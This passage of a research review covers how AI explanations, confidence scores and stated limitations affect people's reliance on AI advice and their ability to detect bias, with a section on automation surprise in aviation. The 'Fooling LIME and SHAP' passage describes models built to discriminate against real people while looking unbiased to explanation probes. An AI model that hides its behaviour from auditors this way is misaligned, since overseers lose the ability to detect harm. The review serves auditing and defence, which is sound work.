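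Performance did depend on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both on fake hotel reviews and on pictures of birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the combination 69%. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. People who are good at a task may also be good at telling when to overrule the AI. If so, an analyst who reads snowy images better than the classifier does will probably gain from its advice, while a loan officer who predicts defaults less accurately than the score may only make the decisions worse.

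### Language models that argue for their answers

Most of these experiments used highlighted words or numbers as explanations. Language models can write a fluent case for any answer, including a wrong one. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared more and less persuasive explanations. On average, the explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions but didn't make their decisions more accurate or their confidence better calibrated. Reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. People also took longer to decide, and their decision times varied more.

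The form of an explanation can affect how badly it misleads. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of people judging feedback from tutors, describes earlier work in which misleading pictures persuaded people more than errors in text did. The two together produced a "double misdirection", but people were more likely to question the AI when picture and text conflicted. In the same work, causal explanations helped people recognise when the AI was unreliable.

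The most encouraging recent evidence comes from a trivia tournament. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded 23 experienced players, in nine teams, working with 16 AI systems. On one type of question, each team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and gave a final answer. Over 1,440 such decisions, the teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. Someone who always picked the better of the two AI answers would have been right only 78% of the time.

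Teams abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in only 1.7% of the cases where that could happen, and failed to adopt a right answer in 3.9%. They gave up wrong answers 12% more often when the explanation cited specific clues from the question, which a player can check in seconds. In one round, a team switched to the correct answer from the less confident of two systems because, as a player put it, "I trust [System 1's] citation more."

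But the tournament doesn't prove that citations caused the better decisions. Gor and colleagues didn't assign explanations at random, and a system that cites clues may be answering an easier question. Players also responded to superficial features. The presence of quotations was a good predictor of whether players would choose an explanation, but understanding of the question and coherent reasoning were better predictors of whether it was right. Of the leading features, only grounding in evidence predicted both. Rewarding a model for winning users' agreement might therefore lead it to quote more without giving better evidence.

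The systems were also built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each got between 30% and 80% of the questions right. Newer models would make fewer mistakes for the players to catch, and those mistakes might be harder to notice.

### Why the results disagree

Researchers have offered several accounts of these mixed results, and each fits only some of them. One is that people treat any explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contains. This fits the persuasive language-model explanations, the beer reviews and the law questions, where explanations made both right and wrong advice more convincing. It doesn't fit the maze results well, because written directions didn't lead people to accept more wrong exits. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the workings of a two-feature model reported slightly more confidence in its predictions than people who saw only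 the price from an eight-feature model, but they followed it no more closely.

The effort of checking explains the maze results and the effect of the bonus. It also accounts for many experiments in which explanations had no effect. Reading an argument about a law question may take as long as answering the question, so the argument saves no effort. But the theory is hard to reconcile with explanations that *increase* overreliance, because a person who doesn't bother to check an explanation should behave as if it weren't there. It is also hard to reconcile with the longer decision times for persuasive explanations, since people apparently spent more effort on average but made no better decisions.

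Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only if it lets the person verify the answer. It compares this to some hard problems in computer science, whose solutions may take an enormous search to find but are quick to check. Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer. Even a perfectly faithful list of the factors behind a credit score doesn't show whether the borrower will repay.

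Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they did just as well with only the AI's answers and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but five is a small number, and Fok and Weld classified the experiments after the results were known. Verification can't be enough, since people could verify the answer with the line in small mazes and with written directions in large ones, and neither helped. Verifying also has to take less effort than doing the task or trusting the AI. The gain on book reviews remains an exception, because people can't use highlighted words to verify whether a review is positive.

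This account is discouraging for lending, because a loan officer can't verify a prediction about the next two years. The officer can still check the facts behind the prediction. If an explanation lists two missed payments and the file shows one, the officer has found an error in the input. A rule could require explanations that make such comparisons quick.

Poor measures explain much of the early optimism, because total accuracy rises whenever people defer to an AI that outperforms them. They may also explain some of the later disagreement. In their review of 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, Raees and Papangelis count seven in which the intervention had a positive effect, five in which it had a negative effect and six with no explicit effect. *On Interpretability and Overreliance* used better measures, controlling for people's prior beliefs and defining how far it was reasonable to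 rely on the model. It still found that interpretable models can cause overreliance, and that the amount varied between models that seem equally easy to interpret.

Finally, the participants may be unrepresentative. Most were crowd workers with no expertise and little at stake, and *AI Knows Best?* cites evidence that non-experts are more prone to overreliance. Averages may also hide differences between people. In *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* (2025), participants' experience and openness affected which kind of explanation helped when they guessed geographical locations.

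The trivia players' low error rates seem to support this account, but those players answered first and saw two AI systems, so expertise may not be the reason. They also failed to switch 64.5% of the time when one system agreed with their team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, and stronger teams were especially prone to this. Crowd workers did benefit from explanations in large mazes, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant.

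Whether users can verify an AI's answer and how much effort checking takes together explain most of the cases where explanations helped. To explain the cases where they did harm, we still seem to need something like the idea that users treat an explanation as a sign of competence, because an explanation they can't check may persuade them anyway.

### Confidence scores and stated limitations

A buyer who wants better reliance can ask for support other than explanations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that different tasks may need different kinds of support. One of its studies reveals the AI's prediction and the explanation in separate stages to measure what each contributes. Few experiments do this, and even fewer compare explanations directly with other kinds of support.

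Confidence scores have had the fairest comparison with explanations, and in the work by Bansal and colleagues they did just as well. They are also quick to read and easy to display. But Bansal and colleagues had first corrected the scores on the reviews, because the model's own were badly calibrated. The trivia teams saw uncorrected scores. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one system answered carbon with 93% confidence and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. When teams relied on confidence to revise an answer, they were right only 52% of the time. A requirement to show confidence scores therefore needs a calibration test, and if users see more than one system, the scores must mean the same thing in each.

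Stating a system's limitations appeals to drafters because a supplier can do it once, before anyone uses the system. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with a representative sample of 418 people in the UK. Each looked at 15 images of skin lesions, shown with an AI's melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map. Beforehand, some saw no example predictions, and others saw confident ones, unconfident ones or one of each. A final group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the output greatly. Participants then rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy.

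The examples alone had no reliable effect on how well trust matched performance. Compared with no examples, the warning about altered images affected the ratings of individual cases, but not consistently. The difference was significant for three of the six measures of the AI's performance when people rated their trust, and for four when they estimated its accuracy. A general questionnaire about trust showed no reliable effect. People's calibration also didn't improve over the 15 cases, but they had little to learn from because they never found out which predictions were right.

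Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had learned beforehand. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how closely case-by-case trust matched the AI's performance, while the introduction added about 3%. But part of that gap may come from how the match is calculated. If everyone gave a trust rating of 70% on every case, people whose cases the AI got 70% right would look well calibrated, and people with harder cases would look poorly calibrated. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. The study also measured ratings, not decisions, and everyone saw the same explanations, so it can't show how stated limitations compare with explanations for improving reliance.

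The warning was also rather general. Users can't work out from "Small changes to an image can alter the score" which particular scores to doubt. The note about unusual apartments worked better, perhaps because it appeared beside the case it applied to.

### Practice with feedback and forced reflection

Practice can teach people where a system fails, provided they find out when it was wrong. During the trivia tournament, teams got better at choosing between AI systems that disagreed, picking the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% later. In another part of the game, teams could stop an AI system from answering by itself. Eight of the nine teams gained points by doing so and captured 79% of the greatest possible gain, although they usually acted too late. The tournament had no comparison group without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice at the game.

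Asking users to correct a system can lower their trust in it. Honeycutt and colleagues had some people redraw the boxes that a program placed around objects in images, while others only marked its outputs right or wrong. Those who redrew the boxes trusted the program less and thought it less accurate, though its accuracy was the same for everyone. Correcting the program had no such effect in a more subjective task, choosing the words that best identified a text's topic. An employer that uses staff corrections to improve a model shouldn't count that work as training in when to rely on the model.

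Feedback is also hard to arrange in the jobs that need it most. A loan officer may wait two years to learn whether a borrower defaulted, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Practicing on old files with known outcomes avoids the delay, but those outcomes exist only for people who received loans.

Forced reflection needs no feedback, and asking for the user's own answer first has some support beyond the meal experiment. In the third apartment experiment, people estimated every price before encountering the model. Those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than people who saw them in the first two experiments. The main disadvantages are the added time and the loss of some good advice. A 30-second wait on each of 300 images would add two and a half hours to an analyst's shift. Asking for the analyst's own label first only on images the software flags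 as unusual would take much less time, provided that the flag is reliable.

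## Whether users can recognise bias from explanations

An analyst can judge every detection carefully and still not notice that most of the classifier's mistakes happen in forests. Policymakers and researchers often recommend explanations because they assume explanations help users catch this kind of bias. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) reported in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that there was no reliable evidence on whether existing methods do so. The answer depends partly on which kind of bias the drafter means.

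### Five meanings of "bias"

In its main sense, bias is a systematic error that affects some groups or conditions more than others. The word also has several other meanings in requirements, and each needs different evidence.

| Meaning | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal error rates | The vehicle classifier raises false alarms in 40% of forest scenes and 5% of scenes in open country | Counting errors separately in each condition |
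| Reliance on a spurious cue | An x-ray model responds to a hospital's tag on the image | Adding or removing the tag and watching the output |
| Use of a protected trait or a proxy for it | A credit score deducts points for being a woman, or for having attended a women's college | Reading the model if it is small, and checking which inputs predict the trait |
| Political slant | A language model summarising a border clash calls one side "soldiers" and the other "militants" | Comparing many summaries of similar events with the sides swapped |
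| The user's own bias | A loan officer accepts refusals more readily for one group of applicants | Comparing the officer's decisions on similar files |

A system can have one of these biases without the others. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research showing that ignoring a protected trait doesn't by itself make a system fair, and that a system can be fair while using one. If a hospital tag is equally common on men's and women's x-rays, a model that relies on it treats both alike until the hospital changes its labels.

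Even when a credit score is equally accurate for two groups, its errors can harm one more than the other. Suppose it assesses 100 men and 100 women and is right about 90 of each. If all ten mistakes about women are refusals of people who would have repaid, and all ten mistakes about men are loans to people who default, the errors harm the women and benefit the men.

Of the five meanings of bias, political slant is the closest to the Pentagon's "objectivity" criterion for AI models. It is also the hardest to measure, because people often disagree about what a neutral answer would be, so testers have no agreed errors to count. A contract that only requires users to be able to "detect bias" lets the supplier choose whichever meaning is easiest.

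### How many outputs a user would have to see

Unequal error rates appear only across many outputs, and a user may see too few to notice them. If the classifier raises a false alarm in 40% of forest scenes, each scene has a 60% chance of containing none. An analyst who sees two forest scenes has a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) of seeing no false alarm. That chance falls below 5% only after six scenes. This assumes that the scenes are independent and that the analyst recognises a false alarm on sight. Images from a single flight tend to resemble one another, so in practice the analyst would probably need to see more scenes.

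Noticing a false alarm in a forest also doesn't show that forests are worse than other terrain. For that, someone has to compare two error rates, and the standard formula for the number of cases needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true error rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does. For error rates of 10% and 20%, the formula gives 196, or about 200 cases per group. For 10% and 12%, it gives about 3,800.

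A loan officer who handles ten files a day, one in twenty of them from a minority group, would need 400 working days to see 200 files from that group. The officer would then have to wait for the outcomes, and might not know which applicants belonged to the group.

An explanation of one output doesn't reduce these numbers, because it contains no information about how often the system is wrong. But it can reveal a cause. If a points model deducts five points for being a woman, one explanation is enough to show that the model uses gender. An officer who sees that deduction has good reason to report it, even without knowing how many women have been refused a loan because of it.

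### Visible cues and unexpected ones

In the best-known success of this kind, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME, an explanation method they created, to show that a classifier for telling wolves from huskies recognised wolves by the snow in the background. This flaw is easy to recognise because anyone can see snow in a picture and knows that it isn't part of a wolf.

Such demonstrations usually start with a flaw that the researchers already know about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations also help people who don't know what to look for. They trained models on images of hands, knees and dogs after adding an artificial cue to one category. The cues were a hospital tag on the hand x-rays of children who had not reached puberty, a pattern of stripes, and a slight blur in the background.

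They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. A model counted as dependent on a cue if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into the marked category. For a clean model, the figure had to be below 10%. They tested four kinds of heat map, one method that scores how much a named concept matters to the model, and another that finds the training images with the most influence on an output.

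When an image contained the tag or the stripes, heat maps usually highlighted them if the model depended on them. None of the maps reliably revealed the blur. The maps also gave no clear sign of a problem on images without the tag, and a user may have only such images if the cue is rare. But the maps partly highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the model, but it doesn't prove that the model relies on the tag.

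Some of the measurements are less discouraging than the conclusion. On hand x-rays without the tag, three of the four heat-map methods gave noticeably different pictures for dependent and clean models, with similarity scores between 0.35 and 0.39, where anything above 0.75 counts as high. The maps may therefore have contained some evidence of the problem, but a hospital normally has no clean version of its model for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to evaluate explanation methods and argues that some may be effective at detecting unknown cues.

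Adebayo and colleagues also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only some learned beforehand that the classifier might rely on spurious cues.

| Median rating of a model that relied on a spurious cue | No warning | Warned about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |
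| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the defective model. Explanations made the others less enthusiastic, lowering their median rating from 4 to 3. But a rating of 3 is neutral, and people shown influential training images gave a sound model the same rating. Explanations seem to have created some doubt without giving people enough reason to act on it.

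The concept scores worked because someone had chosen the relevant concept to test. This limits their use, since the method can detect reliance on hospital tags only if someone has thought to test for them.

### Clinicians and a model that looked at age

Experts might recognise bias better than crowd workers do, especially if the explanation points directly at the flaw. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, published in 2023. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the study. The clinicians read case histories and chest x-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

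Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI. They then assessed three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one. One of the biased models rated anyone aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas that most influenced the model. For the age-biased model, the maps highlighted bones, whose density falls with age, rather than the lungs.

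| | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Accurate model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model, with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps helped clinicians recover 2.3 points of the accuracy they had lost by using a biased model, but the margin of error ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The study therefore can't rule out a useful benefit, though even a gain of 7.2 points would have restored less than two-thirds of the accuracy they had lost.

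These explanations were reasonably faithful, and the cue was visible. But to recognise the bias, a clinician had to notice that the map highlighted bone, realise that bone density indicates age, and infer that the model was judging patients by their age. Many had no reason to look for this. According to *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, 66.7% of the clinicians didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics.

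Each clinician also saw only three outputs from biased models, mixed with three from an accurate one, so the study doesn't show what they would notice after months of use. It didn't cover the newer language models that interpret medical images and describe them in words. *Can Vision-Enabled Large Language Models Interpret Selected Static Urologic Images?* cites evidence that those models also use irrelevant features of an image, and concludes that a hospital can't avoid bias just by choosing the right model.

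### Explanations that hide bias

The explanations in the clinicians' study at least pointed to the bias, but two studies from 2019 show that a supplier can produce explanations that hide it.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to help judges decide on bail. The students most wanted it to consider previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court, and most opposed its using race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted. To serve as explanations, they also built three simpler imitations of the model, each of which agreed with it in at least 97% of cases.

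Forty-one of the students each saw either the real model or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four | 70% |
| Explanation with the two wanted facts but not race or gender | 88% |

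Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes.

The deception works because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race and gender, so an explanation can match the model's predictions while using different inputs. Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students query the model through an interactive tool, which could show separately how the model treated defendants of different races or genders. Only one of the six trusted the model. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people recognise bias better when they can ask about a group directly.

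Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest supplier can manipulate automatic explanations too. LIME and SHAP feed a model altered copies of a case. These copies often look unlike any real person's record, so a supplier can build a model that discriminates against real people but gives unbiased results for the copies. They did this with data on criminal defendants, crime in American communities and German loan applicants. Their models based decisions purely on race or gender, yet in most cases the explanations ranked a harmless feature first. LIME was more vulnerable than SHAP.

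Researchers have since worked on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). But a buyer doesn't have to wait for a better explanation method, because the trick hides discrimination only on artificial cases. The model still discriminates against real applicants, so a tester can find the discrimination by counting its decisions about them by race or gender. The supplier can't hide this difference by changing the explanation, though the counts don't establish its cause.

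### When an explanation mentions gender

Most suppliers aren't trying to deceive anyone, and an honest explanation may list a protected trait. Schoeffer and colleagues tested whether such explanations lead people to better decisions. Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. They all received the same AI recommendations, whose errors followed gender stereotypes. One group saw explanations that highlighted gendered words, a second saw explanations that highlighted words relevant to the job, and a third saw no explanations.

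In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that people who saw gendered words highlighted thought the AI less fair and overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words highlighted. Their overrides were no more likely to be right, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But their overrides reduced the gap between men's and women's error rates, while explanations with job-related words widened it.

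Fairness can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the AI labels 20 women as teachers, and 10 of them are professors. A reader who suspects bias and changes 10 of the labels at random will, on average, correct five and make five correct labels wrong. There are still 10 errors, but half of them now label teachers as professors, whereas all of the AI's errors labelled professors as teachers. An employer may well prefer this result, but the reader hasn't learned to recognise which recommendations are biased.

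The experiment also shows that explanations can be an unreliable way to judge whether a system is biased. Every group saw the same recommendations, so the system was equally biased for all of them, but whether people noticed the bias depended on which words the screen highlighted.

The problem is worse when a model uses a proxy. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 crowd workers to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with the help of a model biased against women. Some workers had a model that used the applicant's gender, while others had one that used the applicant's university and was biased through its treatment of women's colleges. In each round, the model approved three of the five men and two of the five women, so the women's approval rate was 67% of the men's. American regulators treat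 a ratio below 80% as a warning sign of discrimination.

When the model used gender, a chart of how each fact contributed to the prediction helped workers see that the model was unfair. When it used university, the chart did not significantly change how fair they thought it was. In both cases, workers who saw the chart approved fewer women. Some came to rate the colleges as the model did, and one justified a prediction by writing that "The applicant didn't go to a good college."

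The chart made workers more accurate, but only when measured against the experiment's own data. Goyal and colleagues had assigned genders to real loan records so that women more often repaid late, to imitate a history of discrimination. Agreeing with the bias therefore counted as correct. A real lender has the same problem if its records reflect past unfairness, because a model that repeats the unfairness will score better when tested against them.

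In a second round, Goyal and colleagues told workers about the bias. Telling them only that the model failed the 80% test had no effect on those without charts. Some workers in the university group also learned which colleges were attended mostly by women. This helped them see the unfairness, but without charts it didn't significantly change the approval gap. Among workers with charts, information about the bias led to more approvals for women when the model used university. This mostly reversed the harm from the charts, since these workers' decisions were not significantly fairer than those of workers who had received neither charts nor warnings. The warnings always came in the second round, so practice may explain some of the change.

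Two newer studies are more favourable to explanations, though both gave people a strong hint about what to look for. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) used charts that explicitly showed a model's ethnic bias, measured against an outside standard, and reports fairer parole decisions. Such a chart is closer to a warning about bias than to an account of how the model works. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), a small group of people rated how much a hate-speech detector relied on racial bias in each case. Their ratings closely tracked the measured bias with some kinds of explanation, including occlusion, which hides each word in turn to see how the output changes. But the researchers had asked these people to look for racial bias, whereas the clinicians in Jabbour's study and the loan workers in Goyal's first round had to think of checking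 for bias themselves.

### The user's own bias

People who check an AI for bias have biases too. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

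Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. The AI was simulated and made far more mistakes than a hospital would accept, so the effect may be a different size in practice. But the result shows that even specialists may be a poor safeguard against a biased model that seemed reliable at first.

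Another common bias is base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to how common something is. Suppose 1% of the women at a screening clinic have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, the test finds 8 of the 10 with cancer but also wrongly flags 99 of the 990 without it. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer, though many people, including doctors, guess a far higher figure.

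A biased model can make this worse. In von Felten and colleagues' experiment on colds, influenza and dengue fever, participants knew that dengue was very rare in Europe. They judged 60 fictional patients with the balanced model and 60 with the one skewed towards dengue, answering before and after seeing the model's advice. The researchers selected cases so that each model was right exactly half the time, so both made the same number of errors but in different patterns.

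Advice from the balanced model lowered the odds that people would choose dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the skewed model raised them by more than half. As people worked through the 60 patients with the skewed model, they also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing its advice. They seem to have learned to associate vague symptoms with a disease they knew to be rare. With the balanced model, people chose dengue less often over time.

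When people's own first answer was wrong and the model was right, they switched to the skewed model's answer only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced model. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the skew and discounted the advice, even when it was good. If so, they still picked up some of the model's bias despite recognising that something was wrong with it. The study was small, and the researchers added the analysis of changes over time after registering their plan, so this result needs repeating.

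The effect may also last after people stop using the system. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions even after they stopped seeing the AI's predictions. A bank that relies on its staff to correct a biased score should therefore also check the staff's own decisions, both before and after they start using the score.

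### What users can use instead

The most direct remedy for seeing too few cases is to give users results from many. Disaggregated error reporting means giving error rates separately for each group and condition instead of a single average. A report on the vehicle classifier might look like this, with invented figures:

| Condition | Scenes tested | Scenes with a false alarm | Likely range of the true rate |
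|---|---|---|---|
| Open country, day | 800 | 40 (5%) | 4–7% |
| Forest, day | 200 | 80 (40%) | 33–47% |
| Forest, night | 10 | 3 (30%) | 7–65% |

An analyst could not tell from the overall rate of 12% how well the classifier works in forests. The last column is also important. Ten scenes are too few to tell whether the classifier works better in forests at night than by day, but without that column it would appear to.

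Detailed reports require a lot of testing. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and day and night make 24 combinations, so testing 200 scenes for each would take 4,800 scenes. A buyer usually has to choose the combinations that matter most. For a credit score, the report should separate wrongful refusals from loans that default, because equal accuracy can hide a difference between them. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, similarly recommends asking "Were patients like mine studied?" and who is harmed by each kind of error.

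Error rates help some users more than others. An analyst who knows that 40% of forest scenes contain a false alarm can recheck every detection in a forest. A loan officer who knows that the score leads to too many mistaken refusals of women still doesn't know which refusals are mistaken. In Goyal's experiment, people who only learned that the model was biased didn't make fairer decisions. The officer could review every refusal of a woman, but might replace one set of errors with another, as Schoeffer's participants did. The people who control the model are better able to correct a gap between groups, so they need the error rates at least as much as the officer does.

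A list of known failures gives users something more specific to look for. An entry might read: "Often labels tractors as missile launchers when there are parallel tracks on farmland." Most participants in these experiments had no such hint. Like the note about unusual apartments, an entry probably works best beside the relevant case. Some workers in Goyal's study couldn't remember which universities were women's colleges, even though they had just seen a chart of them. The list can include only failures that someone has already found, so the supplier has to keep updating it.

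Users can help find new failures if somebody pools their reports. One analyst who sees two forest scenes may notice nothing, but 100 analysts who each see two will together see about 80 scenes with false alarms. To turn their complaints into an error rate, the organisation must also record how many forest scenes they viewed. Even then, the rate will be too low, because people don't report mistakes they fail to notice. Some errors produce hardly any complaints. An analyst may never learn about a vehicle that the classifier missed, and a rejected applicant can rarely prove that they would have repaid. Pooled complaints can therefore show where to test next, but a low number of complaints doesn't show that a system is fair.

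Users also need to be able to ask someone to audit the system. A loan officer who suspects that the score penalises applicants from women's colleges can't confirm this from a few files. An auditor can change only the college in an application, check how strongly college predicts gender, and compare error rates for men and women across thousands of past loans. This requires access to the model, the real decisions and their outcomes, and the applicants' gender where the law allows the bank to hold it. If the contract gives the auditor only the supplier's explanations, the auditor would be as easy to mislead as the law students were.

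## Investigating a surprising output

When a loan officer asks for an audit, it is often because a single file looked odd. An output is surprising if it conflicts with what the user expected, so a user must have expectations before an output can surprise them.

A surprising output is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't always mean the system is wrong. In the invented test of loan files, the software was right in most of its disagreements with the officer. In a few other files, both made the same mistake, so the officer would have had no reason to look again. An organisation that investigates only surprising outputs will miss these errors.

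Suppose that the vehicle classifier puts the label "troop carrier" on what an analyst takes to be a school bus. There are four possible causes, which can also occur together:

- The system is wrong. It responds to snow on the roof of a bus as it does to the pale canvas on an army truck.
- The user's picture of the system is wrong. The analyst believes that it has a category for buses, but this version has only military categories and gives every bus the nearest one.
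- The world has changed. The army has started to move soldiers in old school buses, and the developer has updated the classifier to recognise them.
- The system detected something the user missed, such as a gun mount a few pixels wide.

A surprising label may mean that the classifier is faulty and needs repair, or that the analyst has misunderstood its categories, which a sentence of training can fix. If the bus is carrying soldiers or has a gun mount, the label is right, and an analyst who dismisses it misses a real troop carrier.

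### Automation surprise in the cockpit

Aviation researchers have studied this problem for decades. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) use "automation surprise", a term from their work with Charles Billings, for cases where an aircraft's automatic flight system surprises the crew by acting or failing to act.

The misunderstanding usually begins well before the surprise. A pilot may enter a number in the wrong mode, or the system may change mode by itself. The crew then has a false idea of what the system will do. The displays generally don't make this clear, so the crew notices only when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun to descend. By then they may have little time to recover.

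According to Woods and Sarter, the risk is greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their mental models, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. A classifier that the supplier updates overnight without notice could meet all three conditions.

Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, examined safety reports that American airline crews filed in 2012. They found 234 automation surprises and could identify what set off 213 of them. Pilots' own actions set off 66%, the automatic flight system or another aircraft system 24%, and the environment 7%. But an inquiry that stopped at "pilot error" would have missed that something else, usually an instruction from air traffic control, had prompted 72% of those pilot actions.

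The percentages are uncertain because they come from the pilots' own accounts. Pilots who blamed a component often called maintenance but rarely reported what the mechanics found. Still, the reports show the value of a second observer with different information. When an aircraft strayed from its course, air traffic controllers noticed before the crew did in 63% of cases.

Experience doesn't reliably help people explain a surprise. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe analysed 178 questionnaires that asked airline pilots to explain events in which the automation had worked properly but behaved unexpectedly. When a plane overshot the radio beam that guides it to the runway, 83% of the pilots gave explanations that were all acceptable. When a plane missed its altitude limits during a programmed descent, only 21% did. Neither flying experience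 nor experience with automation predicted who would explain the events well.

The overshoot was easier to explain because a pilot flying by hand can overshoot for the same reason. The descent depended on calculations the pilots couldn't see. Similarly, an imagery analyst can easily guess why a blurred vehicle confuses a classifier, but not why a snowy roof does. Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching pilots what each mode controls, what data it uses, what target it pursues, and what it does when it reaches the target or fails to. They don't think pilots need to know the engineering details.

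De Boer and Hurts, in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots, who each experienced about three automation surprises a year, rarely with serious consequences. Even harmless surprises are worth recording, because the same misunderstanding may matter more another time. Another field study, *Models of Automation surprise*, compared two accounts of why surprises happen. One attributes them to an individual's thinking, and the other to how people and machines make sense of a situation together. The data fitted the second account well, which supports examining displays, procedures and workload as well as the person who was surprised.

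### Why this and not that?

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind, even if they don't state it. Tim Miller (2019), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research from philosophy and the social sciences and concluded that explanations are contrastive, meaning that they answer the question "Why P rather than Q?"

The analyst is asking why the output was "troop carrier" and not "bus". A heat map over the wheels and windows doesn't explain this, because buses have wheels and windows too. If the question were why the output was "troop carrier" and not "tank", the wheels might be the deciding feature.

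Miller notes that the contrast can also be with another object or another time. If the classifier labels one bus correctly and the next one wrongly, the analyst needs to know how the two images differ. If it labelled the same vehicle "bus" yesterday but not today, the reason may be an overnight update, which a version record can reveal and a heat map of today's output can't.

A useful answer names the output the user expected and gives only the difference that decided between it and the actual output. For the bus, it might be "The roof is white. With a yellow roof, the label would have been 'bus'." The analyst can check the first sentence by looking at the image, and the second by changing the roof's color and running the classifier again. The answer should also include the expected label's score, since scores of 0.46 for "troop carrier" and 0.44 for "bus" would be close to a tie.

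Such an answer explains only the classifier's output, so the analyst still needs evidence about the vehicle itself.

Users may want to know what a system is doing before they ask why. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes research by Lim and colleagues in which people wanted to know "why" and "why not", especially when a system behaved unexpectedly. But it also describes a study in which experienced players of a strategy game were more interested in *what* an AI player was doing. The pilots' questions that Woods and Sarter collected include "What is it doing now?" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" A user with little time may need those answers first.

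### The school bus, step by step

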